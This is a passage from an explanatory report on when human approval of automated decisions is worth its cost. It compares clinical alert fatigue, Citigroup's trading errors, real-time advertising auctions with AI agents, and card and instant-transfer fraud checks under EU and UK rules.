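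Hospitals have studied the problem more thoroughly, because their software warns doctors about risky prescriptions and overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.6 million alerts sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted about one in five reminders about recommended care and less than 1 percent of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The study didn't judge each alert, and many of the overrides may have been correct, since about a third of the drug warnings were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

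Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who receives four reminders per visit is about a third as likely to accept each one as a clinician who receives only one. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are correlations, and clinicians who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients, although the analysis adjusted for other illnesses.

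Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians tired of a new reminder over the following months, or that busier clinicians ignored more reminders. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but the two findings can both be right because one covers months and the other a single sitting. The hospital result is based on only six new reminders. Still, it suggests that a firm can keep a warning effective for a long time if it removes the useless warnings around it.

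### Was the design to blame?

A defender of human approval could reply that Citigroup's process was not a fair test of it, because the same person entered and approved the order, the warnings made the important fact hard to find, and a single click dismissed hundreds of them. The FCA similarly calls the pop-up "poorly designed" and says that good ones let traders pause and review an order before placing it.

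A large experiment shows that the design of a check affects how many errors it prevents. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) studied clinicians ordering one patient's treatment for another, a mistake much like typing a number in the wrong field. They randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of two checks or to no check, and followed about 900,000 ordering sessions. Columbia's *Our Impact* describes the checks. In one, clinicians saw the patient's name, gender and age and confirmed them with a click, which reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 percent. In the other, they had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could order anything, which reduced the odds by 41 percent.

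Typing makes people recall whom they are treating, which they don't have to do when they click to agree. A similar check would have suited the London desk. If the software had asked the trader to type the intended dollar value and compared it with the basket's total, the trader would have typed 58 million and the mismatch would have been obvious. Retyping added 6.6 seconds to each session in the trial, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*. That delay matters in a busy hospital, but hardly at all for an order that will take all day to fill.

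Even with the better-designed check, about 59 percent of the errors remained. The trial counted only mistakes that clinicians soon noticed, cancelled and re-entered for another patient, so it didn't measure how well either check prevents errors that nobody notices.

The final confirmation at Citigroup is also a problem for the defence. The trader approved it even though it showed a single total, not a long list, and that total was more than 3,000 times too high. They had just seen the number they expected and dismissed a pop-up that traders were used to dismissing, so they may not have read this one at all. Better design would probably have prevented this mistake, but a firm can't rely on a person to always notice even an absurd number.

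### What a working approval step would have needed

A useful warning would have shown the trader the basket's total value next to the desk's usual order size. If the software couldn't calculate the total, it should have refused the order. Citigroup's system instead responded to a missing total with another warning that the trader could override.

A second person would have helped only if they had checked the order independently. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80 percent of errors together miss only 4 percent, and three miss less than 1 percent. But reviewers who look at the same screen and make the same assumption will miss the same errors.

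Human review had already failed at Citigroup in August 2020, when the bank meant to pay $7.8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but also sent them nearly $894 million of principal. BTW Media reports that three people reviewed the payment and all misunderstood the same setting, and that the final warning did not include the total or the fact that the principal would leave the bank.

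In April 2024, an employee credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025) reports that a second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error. A third employee noticed it 90 minutes after it was posted. Citigroup reversed the entry within hours and said its other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. The Revlon payment, by contrast, led to a two-year legal battle. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, adds that the bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year.

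The second person should therefore work out the amount from the client's request and the planned hedge before seeing what the trader typed. At $200 an hour, a minute of that person's time costs about $3. The delay would have hardly affected the sale, since the trader had already decided to spread it over the rest of the day.

For the largest errors, a hard block is more reliable than either person. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one on the total value of a basket in 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London desk had none until 13 May 2022, 11 days after the mistake. The FCA concluded that such a block would have stopped the entire order. That presumably depends on the block being able to calculate the total, which the soft block failed to do that morning.

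A $4 billion limit is still 69 times the intended sale, so a basket 50 times too large would have passed. The existing $100 million threshold could have covered that gap if baskets between $100 million and $4 billion had needed a second person's approval. Traders could have sent smaller baskets alone, including the $58 million sale if entered correctly, and the software would have rejected anything above $4 billion. This works only if few baskets fall in the middle range. Otherwise the second person would soon approve them by habit, as also happens in the very short reviews some doctors give medical claims.

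Hard blocks can do harm when delay is dangerous. Penn Medicine, which runs the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, describes a trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians that tested a block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. To override the block, clinicians had to certify, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Clinicians facing the block dropped the order after 57 percent of alerts, compared with 13.5 percent under the usual check by a pharmacist. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because the block had delayed needed drugs for four patients, though none came to harm. A trader with a genuine $5 billion basket, by contrast, can usually wait while a manager raises the limit.

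Someone also has to maintain the blocks. In the 14 months to February 2021, traders on other Citigroup desks changed a limit on the size of their electronic price quotes about 985 times without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. In January 2021, a software change accidentally switched off a check for duplicate orders. The bank didn't notice until May, when its system generated more than a million orders for a single stock and the exchange spotted the problem.

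## Online advertising auctions

Much of the advertising on web pages and in apps is sold through real-time bidding, in which computers auction each space while the page loads. Each showing of an ad to one person is called an impression, and every impression gets its own auction. Nobody approves individual bids, because there is too little time and each sale is worth too little to justify paying someone to review it.

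### From page load to ad

Most companies in this market exchange messages in a common format called OpenRTB. *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (Butler, 2016) sets out the sequence of these messages. Butler wrote it for the IAB Tech Lab, a non-profit that writes technical standards for online advertising.

When someone opens a news article on a phone, the publisher's page sends an exchange a request to fill an empty ad space. The exchange then sends a bid request to many bidders, which are programs that buy space for advertisers. The bid request describes the space, the page, the phone and whatever the exchange shares about the reader, such as a location or year of birth. It can also list advertisers and product types the publisher refuses to carry. A field called "tmax" gives the maximum time in milliseconds that the exchange will wait for a bid, including internet delays.

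Each bidder's software checks whether any of its advertisers wants this reader, and returns a price and an ad or an empty reply. The exchange picks a winner from the bids that arrived in time. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays roughly what the runner-up bid. The phone then loads the winner's ad.

Google, which runs one of the largest exchanges, says all the bidding takes around 100 milliseconds. The limit for each request depends on the format and the type of auction, and Google's *Real-time Bidding* gives a range of 80 to 1,000 milliseconds. Magnite, another exchange, listed 250 milliseconds for streaming television in 2015. Bidders can have less time if the request passes through an intermediary. According to the trade site PPC Land, a later version of the OpenRTB standard states that an intermediary should shorten the limit to allow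 for its own processing and the extra network trip.

### Why an early bid gains nothing

Google excludes every bid that arrives after the deadline, and the highest remaining bid wins. If the limit is 100 milliseconds, a bid of $2.10 that arrives after 95 milliseconds beats a bid of $2.00 that arrives after 10 milliseconds. A bidder that meets the deadline gains nothing by responding faster, unlike a trader racing for a stale quote.

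Distance still matters, because a message takes roughly 60 or 70 milliseconds to cross the United States and come back. With a 100-millisecond limit, a bidder in New York would have only about a third of the time left to consider a request from California. Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application* therefore says that companies that want impressions from both coasts will usually need servers on both. Google also requires bidders to answer at least 98 percent of requests in time, and automatically sends fewer requests to those that are often late. But once a bidder has servers nearby, a faster connection gives it only a few more milliseconds to calculate and doesn't reduce the time its rivals have.

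An exchange could double its time limit without putting any bidder at a disadvantage, but readers would wait longer for the ad, and publishers earn nothing if a reader leaves before it appears. Even Google's longest limit, one second, is far too short for a person to read the request and judge the price. That might take a minute, and no publisher would leave the ad space empty for that long.

### A fifth of a cent

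Advertisers quote prices per thousand impressions, and OpenRTB bids use the same unit even though each bid is for a single impression. A $2 bid therefore offers a fifth of a cent.

At $30 an hour, a minute of a reviewer's time costs 50 cents, as much as 250 of these impressions. Even a one-second glance costs about 0.8 cents, four times the price of an impression. Since a perfect reviewer could save the advertiser at most that price, a fifth of a cent, review would lose money even if the exchange allowed an hour for it.

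Data from real campaigns support the same conclusion. The *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), from the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, covers 20.9 billion impressions that participants bought programmatically (through software) for $160 million in the first quarter of 2026. Having people look at each impression for one second would have taken 5.8 million hours and cost about $174 million, more than the ads themselves. This estimate excludes auctions the advertisers lost.

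An advertiser can lose more than the price of the space, for instance if its toy ad appears beside a video of a killing. But the risk from any one impression is far too small to justify a review. A one-minute review would prevent enough damage to cover its cost only if one impression in 200,000 caused $100,000 of damage. At that rate, the advertisers in the benchmark would have suffered more than 100,000 such incidents in three months.

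Both constraints are looser for digital billboards. The newer OpenRTB 2.6, also from the IAB Tech Lab, has one field for the number of people who will see a billboard ad and another for the time it is due to appear. If 1,000 people pass the screen and the price is $5 per thousand, one showing is worth $5. A minute's review costs a tenth of that, which is still a lot to pay for checking a purchase that is probably fine. The sale could also take place well before the showing, leaving time for review. Automated buying of billboard ads is growing anyway. At JCDecaux, one of the largest outdoor advertising companies, revenue from it rose 37.5% in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *JCDecaux beats Q3 target as programmatic revenue climbs 37.5%*).

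### What people decide in advance

People control these auctions mainly by setting limits in advance. Publishers set minimum prices and block certain advertisers or products. Advertisers set budgets and maximum bids, describe the audience they want, and list the sites where their ads may or may not appear. Bidding companies can also filter which requests they receive, which Google's *Introduction to real-time bidding (RTB)* calls pretargeting.

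Bidders can submit ads to Google for review before any auction, and each ad then carries a status showing the result. The reviewer may be software, but a human reviewer would be affordable. Showing an ad a million times at $2 per thousand costs $2,000, while a five-minute check costs $2.50.

*Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,020 marketers in 25 countries. The share using outside AI tools to set bids rose from 42 to 50 percent in a year, but time spent adjusting campaigns by hand fell by only 14 minutes a week, to just under ten hours. DoubleVerify, which ran the survey, sells software for this work and benefits if the remaining manual work looks wasteful. Still, the result suggests that people have plenty left to do after bidding is automated.

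A mistake in these settings can be expensive. In December 2018, Google trainees practising on the company's ad-buying system accidentally started a real campaign. For about 45 minutes it showed blank yellow ads on sites and apps in the United States and Australia, reportedly at around $25 per thousand impressions, many times the usual price. Google agreed to pay the publishers, and press estimates put the bill at up to $10 million. The bidding software worked as designed. As at Citigroup, the error was in an instruction that a second person would have had time to check.

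### What gets past the limits

The ANA's first large study, published in 2023, covered $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion impressions, using data from 21 advertisers and 12 companies that handle their purchases. Of each dollar that entered the buying systems, 29 cents went on transaction costs. Another 35 cents went on ads that nobody could have seen, ads that nobody could measure, fake traffic, and "made for advertising" sites, which exist mainly to show ads and usually have little worth reading. The remaining 36 cents paid for ads that met the study's standard.

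Made-for-advertising sites received about 15 percent of the spending in that study's early results. Several exchanges and ad agencies then began to exclude them, and by the third quarter of 2025 the ANA (2025) put their share at 0.39 percent. It rose to 1.1 percent in early 2026. The later figures come from advertisers who volunteered for the benchmark and are probably more careful than most, so they may exaggerate the fall, though it is too large to dismiss. The number of advertisers supplying data also rose from 21 to 66 between the last two measurements, which may explain part of the recent increase.

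The latest edition, Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), reports that 45.1 percent of spending reached ads that met the standard in the second quarter. It calls this a record, although the ANA had announced 47.1 percent for the third quarter of 2025. Much of the remaining loss involves ads that the software couldn't measure, some of which people may have seen.

The benchmark also splits advertisers into a better and a worse half by how much of their money reaches good ads. In the first quarter, the better half used about 33,000 sites and apps and the worse half about 67,000. The better half also paid less per thousand impressions, $5.45 against $7.40, and the ANA concluded that buying carefully costs less. In the next quarter, however, the better half paid more, $7.90 against $6.55. Shorter lists of sites may well help, but these figures don't show that they consistently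 lower prices.

Fake traffic, usually from programs that pose as readers, took 0.1 percent of spending in the second quarter. That figure covers only what the detection software caught. In 2021, an American court convicted Aleksandr Zhukov of a fraud in which rented servers loaded ads on counterfeit versions of well-known sites. Programs on the servers imitated a person scrolling and moving a mouse, and advertisers paid more than $7 million for the views. Approving each bid by hand would hardly have helped, because a single fake view looked much like a real one. Investigators could find the fraud only by looking for patterns across many views.

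Automated quality checks also have trouble with "AI slop", pages that AI produces in bulk to earn advertising money. An analysis of the benchmark's data by the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry anti-fraud body, and its partners estimated that slop took between 1.3 and 2.4 percent of advertising spending on the open web. TAG (2026) reports that slop had less detected fake traffic than ordinary pages (0.05 percent against 0.32) and that its ads were slightly more likely to be viewable. It scored as premium on the usual measures more than 70 percent of the time. Real people visit these pages and the ads appear on their screens, so the checks are accurate about what they measure, but they don't assess whether a page is worth reading.

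People can ask that question about whole sites. At five minutes each, reviewing the 33,000 sites and apps used by the better half of advertisers would take about 2,750 hours and cost roughly $82,000. That is a lot for one small advertiser but little for an industry that could share the results. The list would need constant updating because new sites cost almost nothing to make. People already do some of this work after the fact, as in the slop analysis, where they verified the pages that software had flagged.

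### AI agents inside and outside the auction

The advertising industry now uses the word "agent" for very different kinds of software, including programs that must finish their work before the exchange's time limit and programs that plan campaigns lasting weeks.

The IAB Tech Lab's main standard for the auction itself is the Agentic RTB Framework. The Lab released a draft in late 2025, and IAB Tech Lab's *Agentic RTB Framework* (2026) provides working code for version 1.0. The trade publication Digiday explains that the agents it covers are software that bids, checks for fraud or adds data about the reader. These agents normally run on their owners' servers, so consulting one means sending a message over the internet and waiting for the answer.

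Under the framework, the owner packages the program and hands it to the exchange or another host, which runs it in its own data centre. According to PPC Land, the program has no connection to the outside world and sees only part of each bid request. It can propose changes to the request, but the host decides which to apply. The host's decision is a kind of approval step, but a machine has to make it because the auction is still running.

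MediaPost's *Tech Lab Unveils Framework For Agentic Media Buying* reports that Anthony Katsur, the Tech Lab's chief executive, expects the framework to cut a round trip of 600 to 800 milliseconds by as much as 80 percent. An 80 percent cut would leave 120 to 160 milliseconds. His starting figure is much higher than Google's 100 milliseconds, perhaps because it covers a longer chain of companies. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab opens agentic RTB framework for container based advertising* reports that the property site Zillow tried a similar arrangement with the exchange Index Exchange in August 2025. The arrangement gave advertisers details about sites that ordinary bid requests leave out.

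Few of these programs are likely to be large language models, partly because of speed and partly because of cost. If a model costs $1 per million tokens (fragments of words) and uses 1,000 tokens per request, each answer costs a tenth of a cent. A bidder that wins one auction in ten would spend one cent on the model for every impression it won, five times the price of the impression. Each decision is worth too little to justify paying for a human reviewer or, at least until prices fall a lot, for expensive AI.

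Language models are better suited to planning and buying whole campaigns, where one answer can govern millions of bids. There are several competing or overlapping standards for agents that do this work. The Current, a trade publication, discusses the Ad Context Protocol, which lets a buyer's agent ask sellers what space they have and arrange to buy it, and the User Context Protocol, which agents use to share information about audiences. An agent that spends ten minutes on a plan misses no auctions, because ordinary bidding software carries the plan out later. A person could spend another hour reviewing the plan, and the delay would do little harm.

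In the large platforms' automated campaigns, such as Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+, the advertiser typically supplies a goal, a budget and some text and pictures. The platform's software chooses the audience, the placements and the combination of words and images, and then bids in each auction. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described a future in which a business would only have to state its objective and connect a bank account.

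Only the bidding has to happen within milliseconds. Software has also taken over choosing audiences and images, but for other reasons, including labour cost. An hour of review at $30 adds 0.06 percent to the cost of a $50,000 campaign but 15 percent to the cost of a $200 one, so a small shop has good reason to let the platform decide. A large advertiser has much less reason, especially as the platform sells the space and earns money from impressions the advertiser might have refused. Campaign plans are also a promising place for human review, because Anthropic found that users rejected plans far more often than individual commands.

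A budget cap still limits the damage if an agent plans badly. Software that wins 1,000 impressions a second at $2 per thousand spends $7,200 an hour, while Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute. Someone who checks the campaign every hour can therefore stop most mistakes before they become ruinous. But a cap limits only how much an agent spends, so an agent can buy 50,000 worthless impressions a day without reaching it.

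### Advertising that people still negotiate

Many automated purchases begin with a negotiation. A publisher and an advertiser agree on terms (a "deal" in OpenRTB), and their software applies them to each impression. In the ANA's 2023 study, 59 percent of spending went to open auctions, according to the law firm Reed Smith. By early 2026, private marketplaces, which admit only selected buyers, had about 61 percent of spending in the ANA's benchmark. The ANA put the private share at nearly 88 percent in the second quarter of 2025, so the figure evidently depends a lot on who takes part. Private impressions cost more, at a median of $7.77 per thousand against $3.58 in open auctions, but the advertiser could choose which sites it would pay for before the bidding began.

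Television networks still sell much of their advertising time through negotiation, often months before a programme airs. Traditional broadcasts received just over half of American television ad spending in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures in *Streaming takes 48.7% of US TV ad spend on 21.9% of impressions* (Rijo, 2026).

Advertisers can afford to involve people in buying these slots because each decision covers many viewers. In 2025, one of the most expensive slots, 30 seconds during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, cost about $8 million and reached about 127 million viewers. That is roughly 6 cents a viewer, too little to pay for ten seconds of a reviewer's time, but for a single $8 million purchase the advertiser can afford to have a team spend weeks on the decision.

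## Fraud checks on card payments and bank transfers

When someone pays by card or bank transfer, a bank has to decide whether the payment is genuine while the customer waits. Software makes nearly all of these decisions. Its mistakes are easier to fix on card payments, because a bank can often take the money back weeks later. A transfer can reach a thief in seconds and leave the thief's account within minutes. The European Union nonetheless requires banks to complete instant transfers within ten seconds, while Britain lets banks hold a suspicious transfer for up to four business days.

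### From the till to the bank and back

Suppose a customer taps a card to pay €60 in a shop. The terminal sends a request to the shop's bank, which passes it to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network forwards it to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer's software checks that the card is valid and that the customer has enough money or credit. A model also estimates the risk of fraud from details such as the amount, the shop, the place and the customer's recent purchases. The answer returns along the same route, usually within a second or two of the tap.

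Computing the risk score takes very little of that time. Visa said in 2019 that its model, which scores payments on their way to the issuer, weighed more than 500 features in about a millisecond. Mastercard said in 2024 that a newer model of its own took under 50 milliseconds.

The card network gives the issuer a few seconds to reply. An advertising exchange ignores late bids, but a card network must still give the shopper an answer. If the issuer misses the deadline, the network can approve or decline the payment on its behalf, within limits the issuer chose in advance. For example, an issuer might let the network approve purchases of up to €100 during a computer failure.

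Approving a card payment only reserves the money. The shop's bank normally collects it a day or more later, and online shops can use that gap for checks that would take too long with a queue at the till.

### Passing the question to the customer

The issuer can also reply with a challenge, mostly for online purchases. The sale then waits until the customer proves who they are, for example by entering a one-time code or confirming the purchase in the bank's app with a fingerprint.

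A challenge is an approval step carried out by the customer, whose time costs the bank nothing. Half a minute of an employee's time at €30 an hour would cost it 25 cents. The customer also knows whether they are trying to buy something, while an employee would have to guess.

For many electronic payments, EU law requires the customer to give two of three kinds of proof: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). Banks may skip this check for online card payments that their software rates as low-risk, up to a limit that depends on their fraud rate. The limit is €100 for a bank with a fraud rate of 0.13 percent or less, and €500 for one with a rate of 0.01 percent or less.

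A joint report by the euro area's central bank and the EU's banking regulator (ECB and EBA, 2025) supports the requirement. It found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the money went to someone outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), where the law doesn't require the check. Some of that gap probably has other causes. Thieves with stolen card numbers look for shops that don't ask for proof, so the rule may have moved some fraud abroad instead of preventing it.

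### Fourteen good customers for each thief

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate model produces many false positives. In Cyprus, about 0.01 percent of card payments in 2024 were fraudulent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Suppose a card issuer handles a million payments at that rate, and its software declines 70 percent of the frauds and 0.1 percent of the honest purchases. It would stop 70 frauds and block about 1,000 honest purchases. The 70 percent is invented, but the 0.1 percent is about the share of legitimate payments that the payments company Stripe has reported wrongly blocking.

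| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 70 | 1,000 | 1,070 |
| Approved | 30 | 998,900 | 998,930 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The software refuses about 14 good purchases for each fraud it stops. If fraud were ten times as common, as it can be in some kinds of online shopping, the same software would refuse about 1.4 good purchases per fraud stopped.

The consulting firm Javelin Strategy & Research estimated in 2015 that about one in five fraud alerts was correct. It put the value of wrongly declined purchases in the United States at $118 billion a year, compared with $9 billion of actual card fraud. These figures are old, and shops surely lost less than $118 billion in sales, since many people pay with another card. Models have also improved. In 2018, researchers at MIT tested a new one on 1.8 million payments from a large bank and cut false alarms by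 54 percent.

Issuers have only a weak financial reason to avoid false declines. In the EU, an issuer can earn a fee of at most 0.3 percent on a consumer credit card payment, or 18 cents on €60. To avoid refunding one €60 fraud, it could refuse more than 300 honest purchases of the same size before it lost more in fees than it saved. A shop that makes €15 on each sale would lose €210 from 14 refusals. Issuers worry more about annoying their customers than about losing fees, because someone whose card fails at the till may use a different one from then on.

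Declined card payments can't wait for human review because the shopper won't stand at the till until an employee picks up the case. The cost of labour isn't the obstacle. In this example, about 93 percent of the declined payments are honest, and one minute of an employee's time would cost 50 cents. Even if the employee approved only half of the honest payments, the saved sales would be worth far more than the cost of the review.

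### Checking an order before it ships

An online shoe shop has hours to review an order after the bank approves the payment and before the parcel ships. A reviewer can compare the billing and delivery addresses, look at earlier orders, and phone the buyer. If the order looks fraudulent, the shop cancels it and the bank releases the reserved money. A five-minute check costs about €2.50, which is reasonable for a suspicious €200 order but rarely for a €20 one.

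CyberSource, a payments company owned by Visa, regularly surveyed North American online merchants in the 2010s. Around the middle of the decade, merchants that reviewed orders by hand checked about a quarter of their orders on average and accepted most of those they checked. The share of all online orders reviewed by hand was probably much lower, because an average across merchants gives a small jeweller as much weight as a giant retailer. Software has probably taken over some of this work since.

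Shops that sell downloads, gift cards or game credits have little time to review an order before delivery, because customers expect to receive it at once. They could hold suspicious orders for an hour, but some buyers would go elsewhere. Instant delivery also attracts thieves to gift cards, because they can resell the codes before anyone has looked at the order.

If a fraudulent payment is approved, the cardholder can dispute it, often for up to about 120 days. The issuer then takes the money back from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop, in a process called a chargeback. This reverses the payment for the cardholder, but the shop has usually lost the goods and also pays a fee. If the buyer passed an identity challenge, the issuer normally bears the loss instead, so shops have a reason to ask for one.

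The shop can contest a chargeback with evidence such as a signed delivery receipt, which matters because some customers dispute purchases they really made. Software approves the payment in two seconds, but people on both sides then have weeks to argue about it. This works because the shop's bank has a contract with the shop and can deduct the money from the shop's later sales.

### Why transfers are harder to take back

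A person who receives a bank transfer has no such contract. In an instant transfer, the payer's bank takes the money from the account and messages the recipient's bank, which credits the recipient within seconds. The recipient may be a "mule", someone who lets criminals use their account. The criminals then move the money to a second mule or a crypto exchange, or withdraw it as cash. The account is often empty by the time the victim has noticed and reported the theft and one bank has contacted the other.

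*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the consultancy Frontier Economics wrote for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, reports that banks recovered at least some of the money in 28 percent of the transfer scam claims that qualified for a refund. They recovered 16 percent of the total value of these claims.

nocash.ro's *The future of fraud fighting* (2026), which reproduces material from the payment company EBA Clearing, describes fraudsters taking advantage of the fact that instant transfers go through immediately at any hour.

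### When the right customer makes the wrong payment

In many transfer frauds, the victim approves the payment, so the fraudster doesn't need to steal a password. For example, a caller claims to be from the bank's security team, warns that thieves have got into the customer's account, and persuades the customer to move their savings to a "safe" one. In Britain, this kind of fraud is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

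Such a payment can pass all the usual checks, because the real customer is using their own phone and fingerprint. A challenge confirms who is paying, but not whether someone has lied to them. The caller may even stay on the line, explain away the warnings and dictate answers to the bank's questions. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, points out that banks have to look for signs of manipulation as well as suspicious devices and transactions.

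The European figures fit this account. The EBA found that strong authentication was clearly associated with lower fraud on card payments, but its effect on transfers was less clear. The ECB put fraudulent transfers at €2.5 billion in 2024 and fraudulent card payments at €1.3 billion. FinTech Global's *Payment fraud hits €4.2bn as criminals adapt to SCA* reports that customers bore about 85 percent of the losses on transfers, largely because scammers had persuaded them to make the payments themselves.

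In Britain, losses from unauthorised fraud, which is mostly card fraud, fell 5 percent to £703.4 million in 2025, while APP losses rose 19 percent to £576.4 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), as reported by Payment Expert (2026). The banks say they stopped £1.68 billion of fraud, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. That share is correct only if the losses counted are the unauthorised ones. Including APP losses lowers it to about 57p, so the 70p figure is of little use for judging how well banks stop scams.

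Fraud warnings on a phone screen are easy to ignore, like the ones the Citigroup trader clicked through. In a survey reported by FF News, only a third of British adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. A vendor backed the survey, but respondents had little reason to understate how careful they are.

A conversation with a person may work better. Banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to speak to a customer directly to interrupt a scam. But calling about every payment would cost far more than it saved. In the first year of the new British rules, scams took about £116 of every £1 million that people sent through Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system. The average scam payment was very roughly £800, so the expected loss on an ordinary transfer of that size is about 9 pence, while a fifteen-minute call costs £5 at £20 an hour. Calling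 only about payments flagged by software would be worthwhile if at least one in 160 of them were a scam and the call always worked. If it worked half the time, at least one in 80 would have to be a scam.

Labour cost is therefore no obstacle to calling about the most suspicious payments, but someone has to reach the customer before the money goes.

### Europe's ten-second rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), known as the Instant Payments Regulation, doesn't leave time for that call. The recipient's bank must make the money available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. If the payer's bank has no confirmation by then, it must immediately return the money to the payer's account.

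Instant transfers in euros had been available since 2017, but at least a third of payment providers still didn't offer them, and some of those that did charged extra. The regulation forbids charging more for an instant transfer than for an ordinary one. Banks in the euro area had to be able to receive instant transfers by January 2025 and send them by October 2025. Most deadlines for EU countries with other currencies fall in 2027.

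A bank can still refuse a payment it suspects, but it has to do so at once. The regulation's main protection against misdirected payments is a check made before the ten seconds begin. As soon as the customer enters an account number and a name, their bank asks the payee's bank whether the two match. If the name is nearly right, the customer sees the correct one, and if it is wrong, the bank warns them that the money may go to somebody else.

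This check should catch typing errors and some cruder scams, but it does much less when the criminal gives the mule's real name and a reason for using it. The check is in effect a soft block, because the regulation doesn't let the bank use it to stop a customer who wants to go ahead. A bank must refund a payment that goes astray because it didn't do the check properly, but a customer who ignores the warning may get nothing back.

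Customers can also ask their bank to limit instant transfers, per day or per payment, and the bank must reject any transfer that exceeds the limit. But the customer can raise the limit at any time before placing a payment order, and under the regulation's preamble the change should take effect immediately. A scammer who can talk someone into sending £20,000 can probably talk them into raising the limit first. A limit that took a day to raise would protect people better, but it would annoy customers who need to make an urgent, legitimate payment.

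Lawmakers took a different approach to sanctions. Many banks used to compare the names on every transfer with lists of people and companies whose assets the EU had frozen. Their software flagged a very high number of payments, the large majority of which involved nobody on the lists. Checking a flagged payment takes longer than ten seconds, so banks rejected the flagged instant transfers, including the legitimate ones.

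The regulation now forbids banks from checking the two parties against these lists during an instant transfer. Instead, each bank must check its own customers at least once a day, and immediately whenever the EU changes the lists. An employee can then spend an hour telling apart two people with the same name without holding up a payment. Banks also have less checking to do, because they don't repeat the check for each transfer.

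Each bank now relies on the other to have done its daily check, so one careless bank could let a sanctioned person receive money. EU countries must be able to fine companies at least 10 percent of their annual turnover for failing to check. The change covers only asset freezes of this kind, and banks must still check for money laundering.

The daily check works for sanctions because they depend on who the customer is, which rarely changes from one day to the next. It can't establish in advance whether a scammer is deceiving the customer, because that depends on the particular payment.

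### Britain's four business days

British transfers usually arrive within seconds too, but the law has never required it. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), a bank normally has until the end of the next business day to deliver the money. An amendment that took effect on 30 October 2024 extended this to the end of the fourth business day if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer.

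If a bank wants to delay a transfer that a customer orders on a Thursday, it must have grounds for suspicion by the end of Friday. By then it must normally also tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what information it needs. It can hold the payment until the end of the following Wednesday, but only to contact the customer or others who may know more, such as the police or the recipient's bank.

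Under the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a payment isn't suspicious just because it is unusual, since people with regular spending habits occasionally make a large purchase such as a car. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions, but the bank needs some factual basis for suspicion before it can use the longer delay. Once the bank has established that the payment should go ahead, it must send it immediately instead of waiting for the fourth day. The FCA also expects that banks will probably need to let customers reach a person, such as by phone or in a branch.

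The FCA's consultation raised a good reason to delay a payment instead of refusing it. A customer who trusts the scammer may respond to a refusal by paying from an account at another bank. A delay of several days gives staff a chance to change the customer's mind, and the guidance confirms that they may try.

The amendment permits delay but doesn't require it. Banks face stronger pressure from a rule that took effect three weeks earlier, on 7 October 2024. It requires them to refund victims of APP fraud up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Banks may deduct up to £100, and they can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover international transfers, payments to crypto exchanges, or most payments between a person's own accounts.

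Banks that received stolen money had generally paid nothing before the PSR made them pay half. The rule recreated part of the chargeback system, in which the recipient's bank is also responsible for the payment. In terms of the cost test, it raised the receiving bank's own loss from a missed scam.

The new liability seems to have changed how some banks treat risky payments. One firm that had not joined the earlier voluntary refund scheme told Frontier Economics that its chief executive had ordered a review of its controls because of the liability. The firm added fraud models, clearer warnings and a system for holding high-risk payments. Its losses were about half its own forecast.

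### Did the British rules reduce scams?

Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment firms that handle 95 percent of Faster Payments. It found that the monthly value of scams was about 21 percent lower in the first year of the refund rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance reported a 19 percent rise in 2025.

The PSR explains that both can be right because they use different dates. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim paid. One set of cases suggests that investment scams may take up to 18 months to come to light, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 probably came from payments made before the rule. Without investment scams, the two sets of data roughly agree. Because of this delay, nobody yet knows how the rule has affected investment scams, which are among the most damaging.

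Some evidence links the fall to the rule. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52 and 94 percent, and these firms had the most to lose from the new liability. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 percent. But unusually bad records often improve on their own, and newer firms may have been catching up with the big banks. Because the rule applied to every firm at once, Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison.

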